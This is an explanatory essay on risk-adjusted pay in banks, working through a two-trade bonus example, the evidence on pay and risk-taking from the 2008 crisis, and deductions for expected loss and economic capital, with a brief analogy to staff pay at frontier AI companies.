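# Risk-adjusted bonuses: how pay design can restrain risk-taking in banks and AI companies, and why discretionary adjustments fail

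## How bonus pools work and why they can reward risk

Risk-adjusted pay depends on the risks an employee takes as well as the profit the employee brings in. Most of the methods come from banking, where regulators pressed for them after the financial crisis that began in 2007. They worried that a bonus tied to this year's profit can reward gambles whose losses arrive later or fall on someone else. The same worry applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, if they pay staff for launching products whose harms show up later.

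A banker usually earns a fixed salary plus variable pay, meaning bonuses and share awards that depend on performance. The bonuses come out of a bonus pool, which is the sum a firm or division sets aside for them, usually a share of its profit or revenue for the year. Several steps separate the firm's profit from an individual trader's bonus, and an adjustment for risk at one step can be almost entirely lost by the next.

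### From the firm's profit to one person's bonus

The Basel Committee's *Range of Methodologies for Risk and Performance Alignment of Remuneration* (2011), a survey of practice by an international body of bank supervisors, describes the process in detail. A firm normally fills the pool at the end of its business year, although it books the expected cost during the year. The simplest rule gives staff a percentage of profit fixed in advance, such as 10%, and leaves the rest to shareholders. Managers often override the rule. If the formula yields less than they think their staff could earn at a competitor, they top up the pool. The Basel Committee points out that a top-up for the whole firm is a subsidy from shareholders to employees. Managers can also shrink a pool that looks too big.

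In a top-down process, the board and senior management set one bonus pool for the firm and divide it among the divisions according to their results. Each division then divides its share, down to individuals, so a trader's bonus depends on the results of the trader, the division and the firm. In a bottom-up process, managers decide what each person should get, and the pool is the sum of those amounts. Hardly any large bank uses only this process, because the total has to bear some relation to what the bank earned. Most combine the two and then have to reconcile the managers' proposals with the amount set at the top.

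In the last step, the firm divides each team's pool among its members, either by formula or by a manager's judgement. A formula gives clear incentives because employees know beforehand what will affect their bonus, but no formula covers everything a job involves. So most firms start from something close to a formula and let managers depart from it.

In the Committee's fairly typical examples from large wholesale banks (banks that serve companies and institutions), the chief risk officer compares the risks the bank took during the year with its risk appetite, the amount of risk the board has approved. The board's compensation committee, which sets senior executives' pay, sees that comparison and may cut the bonus pool, to zero if necessary. The chief executive divides what is left among the division heads, who divide their shares among individuals, taking into account breaches of risk limits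 and overdue audit findings.

In practice, senior management and division heads set bonuses before the crisis largely by bargaining, taking into account what competitors paid, according to the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), a set of standards from a group of national financial authorities. Risk was seldom a main influence. Compensation committees focused mostly on the most senior executives and left everyone else's pay to management. The Federal Reserve's *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011), a review of 25 large banking organisations, found risk staff involved in pay at virtually all of them, though their role at some was still peripheral or informal.

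### The two-trade example

Suppose a trader can make one of two trades each year. The bonus is 10% of any profit and never negative.

| | Risky trade | Safe trade |
|---|---|---|
| Result for the firm | Gains 20 million in 95% of years, loses 500 million in 5% | Gains 10 million every year |
| Average result for the firm, before the bonus | −6 million | +10 million |
| Trader's average bonus | 1.9 million | 1.0 million |
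| Trader's average bonus if the trader also paid 10% of losses | −0.6 million | 1.0 million |

The risky trade brings the firm an average of 0.95 × 20 = 19 million a year in gains and costs it 0.05 × 500 = 25 million in losses, for an average net loss of 6 million. The trader gets 2 million in a good year and nothing in a bad one, which averages 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 million. Choosing the risky trade over the alternative earns the trader 0.9 million more a year on average, while leaving the firm 16 million worse off.

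The last row of the table shows that the cause is the bonus's floor at zero, which is worth 2.5 million a year to the trader (a tenth of the 25 million of average losses). Without the floor, the trader would also pay a tenth of any losses, so the bonus would always be a tenth of the firm's result and the trader would rank the two trades as the firm does. Firms can't simply remove the floor, because a tenth of a 500 million loss is 50 million, which very few traders could pay.

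Lowering the bonus rate from 10% to 5% doesn't change which trade the trader prefers, because it halves both bonuses. The risky trade still pays the trader more on average, 0.95 million compared with 0.5 million. The size of the loss doesn't matter to the trader either. Even if it were 5 billion, the average bonus at the 10% rate would still be 1.9 million. The trader prefers the risky trade as long as the chance of a loss is below 50%, but the firm should prefer it only if that chance is below about 1.9%. Their interests conflict between those two figures, and much of that range is tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss.

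In this example, the loss arrives in the same year as the bonus decision, which helps the firm. If the firm books the 20 million gain at once and any loss appears only after the bonus is paid, the trader collects 2 million every time.

Real jobs can create the same problem. The Basel Committee describes a division that sold credit default swaps, contracts that insure the buyer against a borrower's failure to pay. The firm's internal measure of the division's performance counted the premiums but not changes in the contracts' value, so the firm was in effect paying people to sell as much insurance as they could. The Financial Stability Forum gives a comparison closer to the two trades. One employee trades during the day and holds nothing overnight, while another earns large fees by making long-term loans that could default for years afterward. Many pay systems would treat them alike if they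 made the same profit that year.

The Forum thought that bonuses that rise in good years and barely fall in bad ones encourage risk-taking, even though part of such a bonus is really a salary, which by itself gives nobody a reason to gamble. Employees could still lose out by doing worse than their peers, and taking on tail risk is a good way to look better than them in the short run. An employee whose own bonus hardly suffers from other people's losses also has less reason to report a colleague's reckless position.

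A second reply is that a shared pool offsets one trader's losses against everyone else's profits, so the floor at zero may never apply. In a division with ample other profits and a pool split equally among 100 people, the risky trade would cost the trader 6,000 a year on average and the safe one would bring in 10,000. The trader now prefers the safe trade, but the difference of 16,000 a year is a weak incentive. In practice, firms also pay individuals largely for their own results, which brings back most of the original problem.

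For the same reason, cutting the pool is a poor way to discourage one person from taking risks. The Federal Reserve observed that adjusting only the pool for risk gives everyone under it the same adjustment, which is appropriate only if they all influence risk equally. If the compensation committee spots the risky trade and takes 2.5 million out of the pool, spreading the cut evenly over 100 people costs the trader 25,000, and the risky trade still pays far more than the safe one. Taking the same 2.5 million from the trader alone would wipe out the trader's bonus.

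### Whose loss it is

Owners may still want their traders to take risks. If the risky trade lost 500 million in only 1% of years, it would earn the firm 14.8 million on average, and owners who could stand the occasional loss should prefer it to the safe 10 million. A firm's owners and board decide how much of this risk to accept, and the Basel Committee expects two banks in similar businesses to decide differently. With a 5% chance of loss, the same trade would lose the owners money on average, provided that they bear the loss.

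The owners may not want to stop the risky trade. Suppose they have only 100 million in the firm. A loss of 500 million wipes them out, and the other 400 million falls on lenders, depositors, or the taxpayers who rescue them. The owners' average result from the risky trade is now 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14 million a year, which beats the safe trade. The outsiders lose an average of 0.05 × 400 = 20 million a year. The combined result is still an average loss of 6 million a year, but the owners prefer the risky trade whenever they have less than 180 million to lose.

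The remedy for excessive risk depends on who bears the losses, though people often treat the cases as one. Tying a trader's pay to shareholders' gains and losses helps when shareholders bear the losses, but when outsiders bear them, it gives the trader the same reason to gamble that shareholders have. The Federal Reserve made a similar point about American banks, noting that shareholders may guard less against very large losses, partly because such losses are rare and partly because of the federal safety net, which protects depositors and the banking system. A firm has its own reasons to fix a bonus scheme that costs its owners money, but when the losses fall on outsiders, the pressure has to come mostly from regulators or from creditors who notice the problem.

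### When and how a firm can adjust a bonus

Say the trader makes the trade in March. The firm awards the bonus early the next year. It pays part at once and holds back the rest for several years, which is called deferral. Any loss on the trade can emerge at any time, even after the last payment.

An ex-ante risk adjustment reduces the bonus at the award, to account for risks whose outcome nobody knows yet. It is only as good as the firm's estimate of those risks. An ex-post risk adjustment reduces or recovers the bonus after the award, once a loss or misconduct has come to light. The firm knows much more by then, but a loss that takes ten years to appear will come after most deferral periods have ended. The two forms of ex-post adjustment are malus, which cancels deferred pay before it vests (becomes the employee's own), and clawback, which recovers pay the employee has already received.

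A discretionary adjustment is a change to a bonus based on someone's judgement, without a formula that fixes its size in advance. Discretion can enter at every stage, because the term describes how a firm sets the amount, not when. The lender in the table below is the Federal Reserve's example, and the other entries follow schemes that the Basel Committee describes.

| | By formula | By judgement |
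|---|---|---|
| At the award (ex-ante) | The firm deducts a charge for the capital a division uses before it works out the division's pool | A manager pays less per unit of revenue to a lender who, the manager knows, makes riskier loans |
| After the award, before vesting (malus) | Unvested shares lapse if the bank's return on equity misses a target | A committee decides who was accountable for a loss and how much of their pay to cancel |
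| After payment (clawback) | Executives repay if the group's earnings fail a preset condition | The board demands money back after an extreme loss |

In practice, firms rely mainly on judgement. The Federal Reserve found that every firm it reviewed used judgement at nearly every step of its pay decisions, and that relatively few applied a risk measure mechanically.

### What counts as working

A pay adjustment, whenever it is made, can restrain risk only through what the trader expects when deciding whether to take the risk. A method therefore works only if it changes which choice is best for the employee at that moment. This assumes that people respond to expected pay, which the Basel Committee calls a main assumption behind the whole approach. Employees also have to know the rules beforehand. The Federal Reserve warned that deferral is unlikely to have much effect on risk-taking if staff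 don't understand, when they take a risk, which outcomes will cost them their deferred pay.

In the two-trade example, passing the test means removing the risky trade's advantage of 0.9 million a year. A deduction at the award applies in the 95% of years when there is a bonus to reduce, so taking a little under 1 million off the 2 million bonus is enough (0.9 ÷ 0.95). A penalty that waits for the loss applies in only one year in twenty, so it has to cost the trader more than 18 million (0.9 ÷ 0.05), or nine good years' bonuses. Dismissal and a ruined reputation count towards that sum, but a trader who expects to have moved on by then will discount both. The trader will also discount any penalty that the firm might decide not to impose. If there is an even chance that the firm will waive it, the required penalty doubles to 36 million.

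The deduction also has to fall on the right trades. A manager who takes a million off the bonus for anything that looks risky may also discourage the trader from making the version with a 1% chance of loss, which the owners want. A cut can fail the test and still be worth making for other reasons. Cancelling bonuses after a disaster saves cash when the firm is short of it, and most people would think it fair, even if nobody expected the cancellation when they made the trade.

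## What the 2008 financial crisis showed about pay and risk

Blaming bonuses for the crisis means claiming both that banks' pay gave people a reason to take excessive risks and that they took the risks for that reason. The rules of a pay scheme show whether it rewards risk, but it is much harder to find out whether the scheme changed anyone's behaviour, because nobody can see what the same people would have done on different pay.

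The economist Alan Blinder called poor incentives one of the most fundamental causes of the crisis, and the Federal Reserve listed flawed pay practices among many factors (both quoted in Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010, *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*). Sceptics replied that bank executives had lost fortunes when the shares collapsed, so they must have misjudged the risks. They most often cited the Wall Street investment banks Bear Stearns, which sold itself to JPMorgan in a fire sale in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers, which filed for bankruptcy six months later. Bear Stearns's former chief executive got $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007 (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010, *The Wages of Failure*). By the same measure, Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million.

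### What executives took out before the collapse

Bebchuk and colleagues used company filings to estimate how much money the top five executives at each bank had already taken out. The table gives their estimates for 2000 to 2008, in millions of January 2009 dollars, excluding salaries.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Share sales, less what the executives spent on shares | 1,106 | 850 |
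| Holdings left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

The executives at both banks came out well ahead, while shareholders who held their shares throughout the same period lost most of their investment. The executives kept every bonus from the good years. Both boards had cited record earnings when they set the bonuses for 2006, and neither bank's pay rules required anyone to repay them when those earnings turned into losses.

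Executives made far more from selling shares than from bonuses. Both banks made them wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay, but they had been there so long that an old award became free to sell every year. They therefore always had a reason to care about the current year's share price.

Individual gains varied widely within the group totals. Bear Stearns's chief executive took out $388 million but had started with $360 million, so he gained only $28 million, ignoring what he could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. Lehman's chief executive gained about $222 million.

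The totals show that these executives did not lose everything. They are weaker evidence about incentives, because the executives came out ahead over nine years but a more cautious strategy might have paid them better. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives would have made much more if the firms had survived. Lehman's chief executive cashed out about $60 million a year on average. If an aggressive strategy had a 5% chance each year of wiping out his $931 million stake, his expected loss was about $47 million a year, and the strategy would have had to bring in most of his income to be worth it. At a 1% chance, the expected loss was only about $9 million a year. On these rough numbers, the stake gave him a strong reason to avoid the more likely disaster but a much weaker reason to avoid tail risk.

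Bebchuk and colleagues don't claim that pay changed anyone's decisions. The executives still held a lot of shares when the collapse came, so they probably didn't expect it, and executives who saw no danger would have behaved the same way whatever their incentives.

### Whether chief executives with more at stake did better

Two failed banks aren't enough to show whether pay made a difference, since banks that survived may have paid people in the same way. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared 95 American banks, checking whether each chief executive's pay and shareholdings at the end of 2006 predicted the bank's performance from July 2007 to December 2008. If banks got into trouble because executives didn't share the owners' losses, banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have done better.

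Banks whose chief executives gained more from a rise in the share price did worse in the crisis. The main measure was the chief executive's gain when the share price rose by 1%, which was about $0.5 million at the median. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the banks differed), here roughly 4.7-fold, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Return on equity, which is profit relative to shareholders' money, was 10.5 points lower. Excluding the investment banks made little difference to these results.

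Banks that paid larger cash bonuses relative to salary had lower share returns in a simple comparison, but the link disappeared once Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for the bank's size and how highly the market valued it. They also detected no harmful effect from share options, which many people blamed because options pay off when the share price rises and can't fall below zero. The incentives of the next four executives didn't predict how the bank fared either.

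The chief executives also lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was only $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales of their shares during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none who had hedged them. This is compatible with the steady selling at Bear Stearns and Lehman in earlier years, because an executive can sell some shares every year without foreseeing a crisis.

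Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives with large stakes took risks they thought would be good for shareholders, and the risks turned out badly. But their results are correlations, and comparing banks can't reveal an effect that was the same for all of them. If bonuses pushed the whole industry towards mortgage securities, the banks with the largest bonuses wouldn't necessarily have done worse than the others.

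Measuring the stake in dollars raises another problem, because a stake is worth more after a long rise in the share price, and some banks' shares may have risen fastest because those banks took the most risk. Fahlenbrach and Stulz allow for the share return in 2006 but not for earlier years. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned, which a rising share price doesn't inflate, had no reliable link with share returns. But among deposit-taking banks, a larger percentage went with lower profits during the crisis, so the dollar measure can't fully explain the link between larger stakes and worse results.

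### Why shares in an indebted bank reward risk

If executives with more shares did take more risk, *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2010) offers the explanation that shares in a bank with a lot of debt are a bet made largely with other people's money. Bebchuk (2009) stressed that this problem would remain even if executives' pay exactly matched long-term shareholders' gains and losses.

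In the two-trade example, owners with only 100 million in the firm prefer the risky trade, which earns them 14 million a year on average. An executive who owns 1% of the shares also prefers it, because her expected share is 140,000, compared with 100,000 from the safe trade. Making her hold the shares for ten years doesn't change this preference, since losses beyond 100 million still fall on someone else.

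In a column in the Taipei Times, Bebchuk proposed paying executives a percentage of the bank's shares and bonds taken together. Suppose the firm also has 150 million of bonds, so shareholders and bondholders together bear the first 250 million of a loss. Their combined average result from the risky trade is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 250 = 6.5 million, less than the 10 million from the safe trade. An executive with 1% of both the shares and the bonds would choose the safe trade.

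With only 50 million of bonds, the average is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 150 = 11.5 million, so the executive still prefers the risky trade. The rest of the loss falls on depositors, or on the government that guarantees their deposits. Bebchuk therefore also wanted to link pay to the price of credit default swaps on the bank, which rises when the bank becomes more likely to fail. He also suggested basing bonuses on earnings before payments to bondholders, because banks had often used measures, such as return on equity, that matter mainly to shareholders. He thought regulators might have to push for these changes, since shareholders wouldn't.

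The chief executives' losses don't refute this argument. Someone who makes a bet with good odds has no reason to pull out early, even knowing that it may fail. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay, and a person with that much in one bank may want less risk than its other shareholders do. Higher debt can also hurt the bank's business, since some customers, such as those trading derivatives, want a bank with a high credit rating.

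The debt argument is sound in theory and predicts the correlation that Fahlenbrach and Stulz found. Their own explanation, that chief executives with large stakes misjudged a risk that looked profitable, predicts the same correlation, so researchers can't use share returns and profits to tell the two explanations apart.

### Whether risky firms simply have to pay more

Causation may also run the other way, from risk to pay. Suppose two firms each give an executive shares worth 1 million on average. The shares end up worth either 0.9 or 1.1 million at the steady firm, and either nothing or 2 million at the risky one. Most people would want extra pay to join the risky firm. High pay and high risk would then go together even if pay didn't affect anyone's decisions, in which case cutting pay wouldn't make the firm safer.

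Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) argue in *Yesterday's Heroes* that this accounts for much of the link between pay and risk at financial firms. To rule out the possibility that today's pay caused the risk, they compared pay with how risky each firm's shares had been many years earlier, and found that firms whose shares had been riskier paid more. These firms were also more productive.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that executives' total pay, adjusted for firm size, rose with the firm's exposure to subprime mortgages. Pay was not linked to measures of how well the board controlled management. Pay and risk were both higher where institutional investors, such as funds, owned more of the shares, so investors who wanted risk may have chosen these firms and encouraged them to take it. The Tuck School of Business's *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial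 Crisis?* describes the managers in this account as highly paid servants doing what shareholders wanted.

Using old data on risk helps, but it doesn't rule out an effect of pay. A firm that paid for risk-taking twenty years ago may still do so now, in which case the same practice would explain both its past risk and its present pay. The argument also concerns the total amount of pay, so it doesn't show what happens when a firm ties more of someone's pay to this year's profit, which is what matters in the two-trade example.

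### Traders and other staff

Most of the people who choose individual trades and loans work well below the chief executive. Efing, Hau and colleagues (2014) used payroll records from Austria, Germany and Switzerland in *Incentive Pay and Bank Risk-Taking*, covering 1.2 million employee-years (one employee working for one year) between 2004 and 2011. They could match pay with trading results at 66 banks. They measured incentives by the bonus as a share of total pay for staff in trading and investment banking.

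At the 24 banks with data on both, the chief executive's bonus share had a correlation of only 0.37 with the staff's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A study of chief executives' pay is therefore weak evidence about traders' incentives.

Before the crisis, banks with higher bonus shares earned more from trading, and their trading income varied more from year to year. This correlation alone doesn't show whether bonuses cause risk-taking, because a lucky year in trading also leads to larger bonuses. Averaging the bonus share over four years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

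Efing and colleagues needed an instrument, meaning something that affected traders' bonuses but had no other connection with trading results. They used the bonus share in the bank's other divisions, such as retail banking. Banks that pay large bonuses in their branches tend to pay traders large bonuses too, but a branch employee doesn't usually get a larger bonus because the traders had a good year. The researchers checked whether bonuses in these other divisions rose in years when trading income did, and found no significant link. Their second instrument was the proportion of staff who worked outside trading and investment banking, on the theory that a board with a large retail business supervises its traders differently.

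| Effect of a bonus share 14 percentage points higher, 2003–2007 | Simple correlation | Using the instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Trading income relative to interest income | +0.7 standard deviations | +1.1 standard deviations |
| Year-to-year variation in that income | +1.0 standard deviation | +1.4 standard deviations |

(Both measures are on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few extreme banks from dominating the result.)

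They then asked whether the extra income was worth the extra risk, using the Sharpe ratio, which here is average trading income divided by its variability. Under their assumptions, a bank that maximises this ratio also maximises the combined value of its business to shareholders and lenders. Before the crisis, higher bonuses lowered the ratio, which would mean that bonuses were too large for the good of the bank as a whole. Such bonuses might still have suited shareholders, for the reason Bebchuk and Spamann give. The pre-crisis result is only weakly significant, at the 10% level, and the link disappeared in 2008–2011, after banks had cut bonuses.

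The causal reading assumes that a bank's bonus culture affects trading only through traders' bonuses, as Hau states in *How bank bonuses affect profits and risk*. This may not hold, because an aggressive bank might pay large bonuses everywhere and also set looser limits on its traders. The instrument based on staff numbers is even more doubtful, because a board that supervises its traders less closely could let them take more risk whatever their pay. Efing and colleagues themselves note that weak governance can affect risk directly, through poor risk management. The banks in the sample may also have specialised in different kinds of trading, which the data don't record.

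The estimates fit the years after 2007 poorly. The average bonus share in trading and investment banking fell from 28% to 17%, which Efing and colleagues attribute mostly to political pressure. If a 14-point difference in bonus share corresponds to 1.1 standard deviations of trading income, an 11-point fall should have lowered trading income by nearly 0.9 standard deviations, but on average it didn't fall at all. This doesn't refute the estimate, because markets changed so much in those years, but it is a reason not to rely on its exact size.

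Year-to-year variation is also a poor measure of tail risk. A trader who made the risky trade every year from 2003 to 2007 would have a 77% chance of having no losses (0.95⁵). If so, the bank would report a steady 20 million a year from the trade and look safer than one whose profits moved up and down by a few million. Hau acknowledges that the public data were too limited for a proper analysis of tail risk. He also warns that the findings may not apply to British and American banks, which tend to pay larger bonuses.

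Even so, of these bank comparisons, this one comes closest to showing that pay causes risk-taking. It supports the claim that bonuses made traders at banks in three countries take more ordinary risk before the crisis, but it doesn't show that bonuses produced the rare, enormous losses that brought down banks in 2008.

Loan officers are a simpler case because the outcome of each loan eventually becomes clear. Suppose a bank pays an officer 500 for each loan of 100,000 the officer approves. The bank earns 4,000 if the borrower repays and loses 40,000 if the borrower defaults. It should turn down anyone with more than about a 9% chance of default (4,000 ÷ 44,000), but the officer earns the most by approving everyone.

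Agarwal and Ben-David studied loan officers who moved to pay based on the volume of their lending. According to Efing and colleagues' summary, the officers lent more, and more of their loans defaulted. This is what one would expect if they had lowered their standards to earn more commission. Studying a change in pay can give better evidence of cause and effect than comparing banks, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

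Strong incentives don't always make lending worse. Efing and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in which loan officers with strong incentives were more likely to beat a statistical credit-scoring model at judging borrowers. The effect of incentives probably depends largely on whether the officer's pay falls when a loan goes bad.

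## Deducting the cost of risk before the bonus is set

A bank can make a gamble less attractive by deducting an estimate of its cost from profit before it works out the bonus. The trader then pays for the risk in every good year, whether or not a loss ever comes. In general form, the calculation is:

Bonus pool = bonus rate × (revenue − running costs − funding charge − expected loss − capital charge)

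If the result is negative, the pool is zero. The funding charge is the interest on the money the business uses. Expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. For the risky trade in the two-trade example, this is 0.05 × 500 million = 25 million a year. The capital charge is the return shareholders want on the money the bank keeps in reserve in case losses exceed the expected loss.

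Banks call this reserve economic capital. They calculate it only for unexpected losses, because loan prices and provisions already allow for expected ones, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks* (2009). A bonus formula therefore needs deductions for both expected and unexpected losses, unless the profit figure already includes one of them.

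*Economic Profit and Performance Measurement in Banking* (Kimball, 1998) gives an example of the charges on a loan, as percentages of the amount lent.

| Charge | % of the loan per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of funds | 5.45 |
| Expected loan losses | 1.25 |
| Expenses and overheads | 1.55 |
| Capital charge | 3.00 |
| Interest rate the bank needs | 11.25 |

The bank backs the loan with shareholders' money equal to 12% of its value. Shareholders want 15% a year on that money after tax, which comes to 1.8% of the loan, or a capital charge of 3% before tax at a tax rate of 40%. If the bank lends 1 million at 10%, it makes a pre-tax profit of 17,500 a year, which is 12,500 less than the capital charge of 30,000. A loan officer who gets a share of accounting profit would want to make this loan, but one who gets a share of what is left after the capital charge wouldn't.

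### Economic profit and risk-adjusted return

Economic profit is what remains of earnings after a charge for shareholders' money:

Economic profit = adjusted earnings − (cost of equity × equity used)

The cost of equity is the return that shareholders could earn elsewhere. Risk-adjusted return on capital (RAROC), which Bankers Trust introduced in the 1970s according to the book chapter *Economic capital*, is a percentage:

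RAROC = (revenue − expenses − expected loss + income from capital) ÷ economic capital

Income from capital is what the firm earns by investing the reserve. In an example from Treasury Today, a company has revenue of $16,434 million, expenses of $15,615 million, an expected loss of $221 million, income from capital of $66 million and capital of $8,623 million. Its RAROC is 664 ÷ 8,623, or about 7.7%. If its shareholders could earn 15% elsewhere, it would make an economic loss of about $629 million, even though its revenue exceeds its expenses by $819 million.

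It is better to base a bonus pool on economic profit, which is an amount of money, than on return on equity, which is a percentage. Kimball imagines a manager choosing among three projects with expected returns on equity of 30%, 25% and 20%, at a firm with a 15% cost of equity. All three would add to economic profit, but a manager who wants the highest return on equity will take only the 30% project.

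How the firm adjusts earnings also matters. The consulting firm Stern Stewart markets a version of economic profit called economic value added. For banks, this measure replaces the provision for loan losses with the loans that the bank actually wrote off that year. The expected loss on a new loan therefore doesn't reduce anyone's bonus until borrowers start to default, and only the capital charge reduces bonuses before then.

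### Charging for the risky trade

The table shows the trader's bonus when the bank deducts different amounts for the expected loss on the risky trade. The safe trade carries no charge and always pays the trader 1.0 million.

| Charge on the risky trade | Bonus in a good year | Average bonus | Trader prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 million | 1.9 million | Risky trade |
| 5 million (the bank's model puts the chance of loss at 1%) | 1.5 million | 1.43 million | Risky trade |
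| 9.5 million | 1.05 million | 1.0 million | Neither |
| 25 million (the correct charge) | 0 | 0 | Safe trade |

The correct charge is larger than the 20 million gain, so it removes the bonus entirely. A smaller charge would still change the trader's choice if it exceeded about 9.5 million, the point at which the expected bonus, 0.95 × 10% × (20 − charge), falls to 1.0 million. If the bank knows the size of the loss, its model has to estimate the probability at about 1.9% or more to produce a charge that large.

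An accurate charge also doesn't deter trades that are worth the risk to the owners. When the true chance of loss is 1%, the charge is 5 million and the trader still makes the risky trade, as the owners would want. The trader would switch to the safe trade once the chance of loss passed about 2%, almost exactly where the owners would want.

Adding a capital charge can make up for an underestimated chance of loss. Suppose the bank wants to be 99.9% sure of surviving the year. Even if its model puts the chance of loss at 1%, the bank needs enough capital to cover the full 500 million. At 15% a year, the capital charge is about 74 million, far more than the trade can earn. The charge would also stop the trade when the chance really is 1%. That would be right if the bank had to hold all that capital for this one trade, but wrong if profits elsewhere could absorb most of the loss.

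The protection disappears if the bank uses a lower confidence level. If a model puts the chance of a loss at 1%, it requires no capital for that loss at any confidence level below 99%. The Basel Committee found in 2009 that some banks used lower confidence levels to judge business units than to decide how much capital the whole bank needed, because they thought measures focused on extreme events didn't always give senior managers useful information. But a lower confidence level can leave tail risk out of the bonus calculation altogether.

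The charge also depends on whose losses the bank counts. If the owners have 100 million in the firm and the bank counts only their losses, the charge is 0.05 × 100 million = 5 million, too little to change the trader's choice. To protect lenders and taxpayers, the bank has to charge for the whole 500 million loss.

### What banks deducted in practice

The Basel Committee's 2011 report describes the deductions that supervisors found in banks' pay schemes. Banks had mostly reused risk measures from other parts of the business, so the deductions had the same faults as those measures.

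Many deductions worked through the interest that a bank's treasury department charged business units on the money it lent them. The treasury can charge more to units whose assets would be hard to sell. In one scheme, units paid short-term rates to fund assets that were easy to sell, and long-term rates or even the cost of equity to fund those that weren't. For example, a desk that earns 5% on 1 billion of hard-to-sell bonds makes a profit of 30 million if it is charged a short-term rate of 2%, but only 10 million if it is charged a long-term rate of 4%.

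The charge depends on whether the bank classifies assets by how easily they sell in normal markets or in a crisis. Many banks were moving towards using crisis conditions, but they hesitated to use those of 2008 because they thought the charges would be too high, given how unlikely such conditions were to return.

Banks also recorded some positions at less than their market or model price to allow for the chance that the other party wouldn't pay, for doubts about the pricing model, or for the lower price a buyer would demand. These discounts reduced profit and therefore the bonus pool. Discounts go out of date as markets change, so the Committee wanted banks to revise them regularly, with advice from the risk department to keep them impartial.

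Capital charges were becoming more common. One large bank based its bonus pools mainly on pre-tax profit, economic profit and return on risk-weighted assets (riskier assets count for more). The Committee thought the bank should take more account of the cost of liquidity (ready access to cash). Another bank deducted a charge for economic capital that covered market, credit, operational, reputational, liquidity and legal risks. The Committee warned that this scheme depended heavily on the accuracy of the bank's capital model.

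A medium-sized retail bank came closest to making a deduction like the 25 million charge in the two-trade example. It estimated the expected loss on each customer and subtracted it from the profit on that customer, which let it calculate a risk-adjusted profit for each group of customers at each branch.

Banks used these measures much less for pay than for other decisions. In 2009 the Basel Committee reported that compensation ranked quite low among the uses of economic capital in business units, well behind decisions about where to put capital. In October 2010 the Committee wrote that banks had not effectively put the principle of risk-adjusted pay into practice, though more banks had adopted risk-adjusted measures by 2011.

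### From the whole firm to one person

A firm can calculate its economic profit and RAROC from its accounts and total capital. To calculate them for a division, it has to allocate shared costs and capital, and the allocation method can change the results enormously.

Kimball illustrates this with a fictional bank built from the data of three real lenders, one of which makes subprime loans, to people with poor credit records. If the bank gives its subprime division as much capital as the real subprime lender had, the division gets $1.7 billion. If it gives the division enough capital to make its estimated risk of running out equal to the credit card division's, the division gets $4.8 billion. The division earns about $744 million a year before tax. After a 15% charge on capital, its economic profit is $494 million with the smaller amount of capital and $20 million with the larger. A bonus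 pool of 10% of economic profit would therefore be $49 million or $2 million.

Divisions also rarely all lose money at once. If the bank matches every division's risk to the credit card division's, the three need a combined $10.6 billion in capital, but the bank as a whole needs only $4.3 billion for the same level of safety. Somebody has to decide which divisions benefit from the difference. According to *A New Approach to Optimal Capital Allocation for RORAC Maximization in Banks*, some scholars think dividing capital among units is essential for controlling risk in advance, while others think it is useless.

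Below the level of the division, a risk can be left out of everyone's results. The Basel Committee describes a firm that judged its capital markets division on the total return on its assets but excluded gains and losses from changes in credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. The extra interest on riskier assets counted toward the division's results, but nobody had a reason to manage the risk that borrowers would become less creditworthy.

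The Committee wanted banks to measure risk as close as possible to the person who takes it, for example by judging lending officers on their own loans. This is harder when several teams work on the same deal, and tracking each person's risks can require expensive computer systems. In practice, banks mostly used formulas to adjust bonus pools and seldom to adjust individual bonuses. In the Committee's case study of a fictitious wholesale bank, divisions pay capital charges for credit, market and liquidity risk, but the formulas usually adjust individual bonuses only for senior managers.

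A shared bonus pool spreads even a correct risk charge across everyone in it, as it does any other cut. Suppose a division with thousands of staff makes 1 billion in profit, including 20 million from the risky trade, and pays 10% of profit in bonuses. The bank deducts the correct charge of 25 million from profit, which cuts the pool from 100 million to 97.5 million. If the division shares out the pool according to the profit each person brought in before the charge, the trader gets 2% of it, or 1.95 million. The charge costs the trader only 50,000, and the risky trade still pays nearly twice as much on average as the safe one. To change the trader's choice, the bank has to deduct the charge from the trader's own profit before dividing the pool.

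Tying part of a manager's pay to the results of other units only partly solves the problem. In an example from Kimball, a manager receives 0.7% of any increase in her own unit's economic profit and 0.3% of any increase elsewhere in the firm. She rejects a project that would cost her unit 100,000 and earn other units 200,000, because it would reduce her pay by 100. By the same arithmetic, she would accept a project that earned her unit 100,000 but left other units with expected losses of 200,000.

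Top-ups to match competitors' pay can also cancel out a charge. The Committee listed this and the difficulty of measuring risk among the main problems with ex-ante adjustment.

### Losses missing from the data

If a model is based on past results, its data may not include the loss it is supposed to charge for. The risky trade has a 60% chance of going ten years without a loss (0.95¹⁰), and a bank that relied on those ten years might charge nothing. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the annual chance of loss was below 1.9%, the bank would need more than 150 years without a loss. Records of similar trades provide less evidence than the same number of independent records would, because similar trades tend to lose money at the same time.

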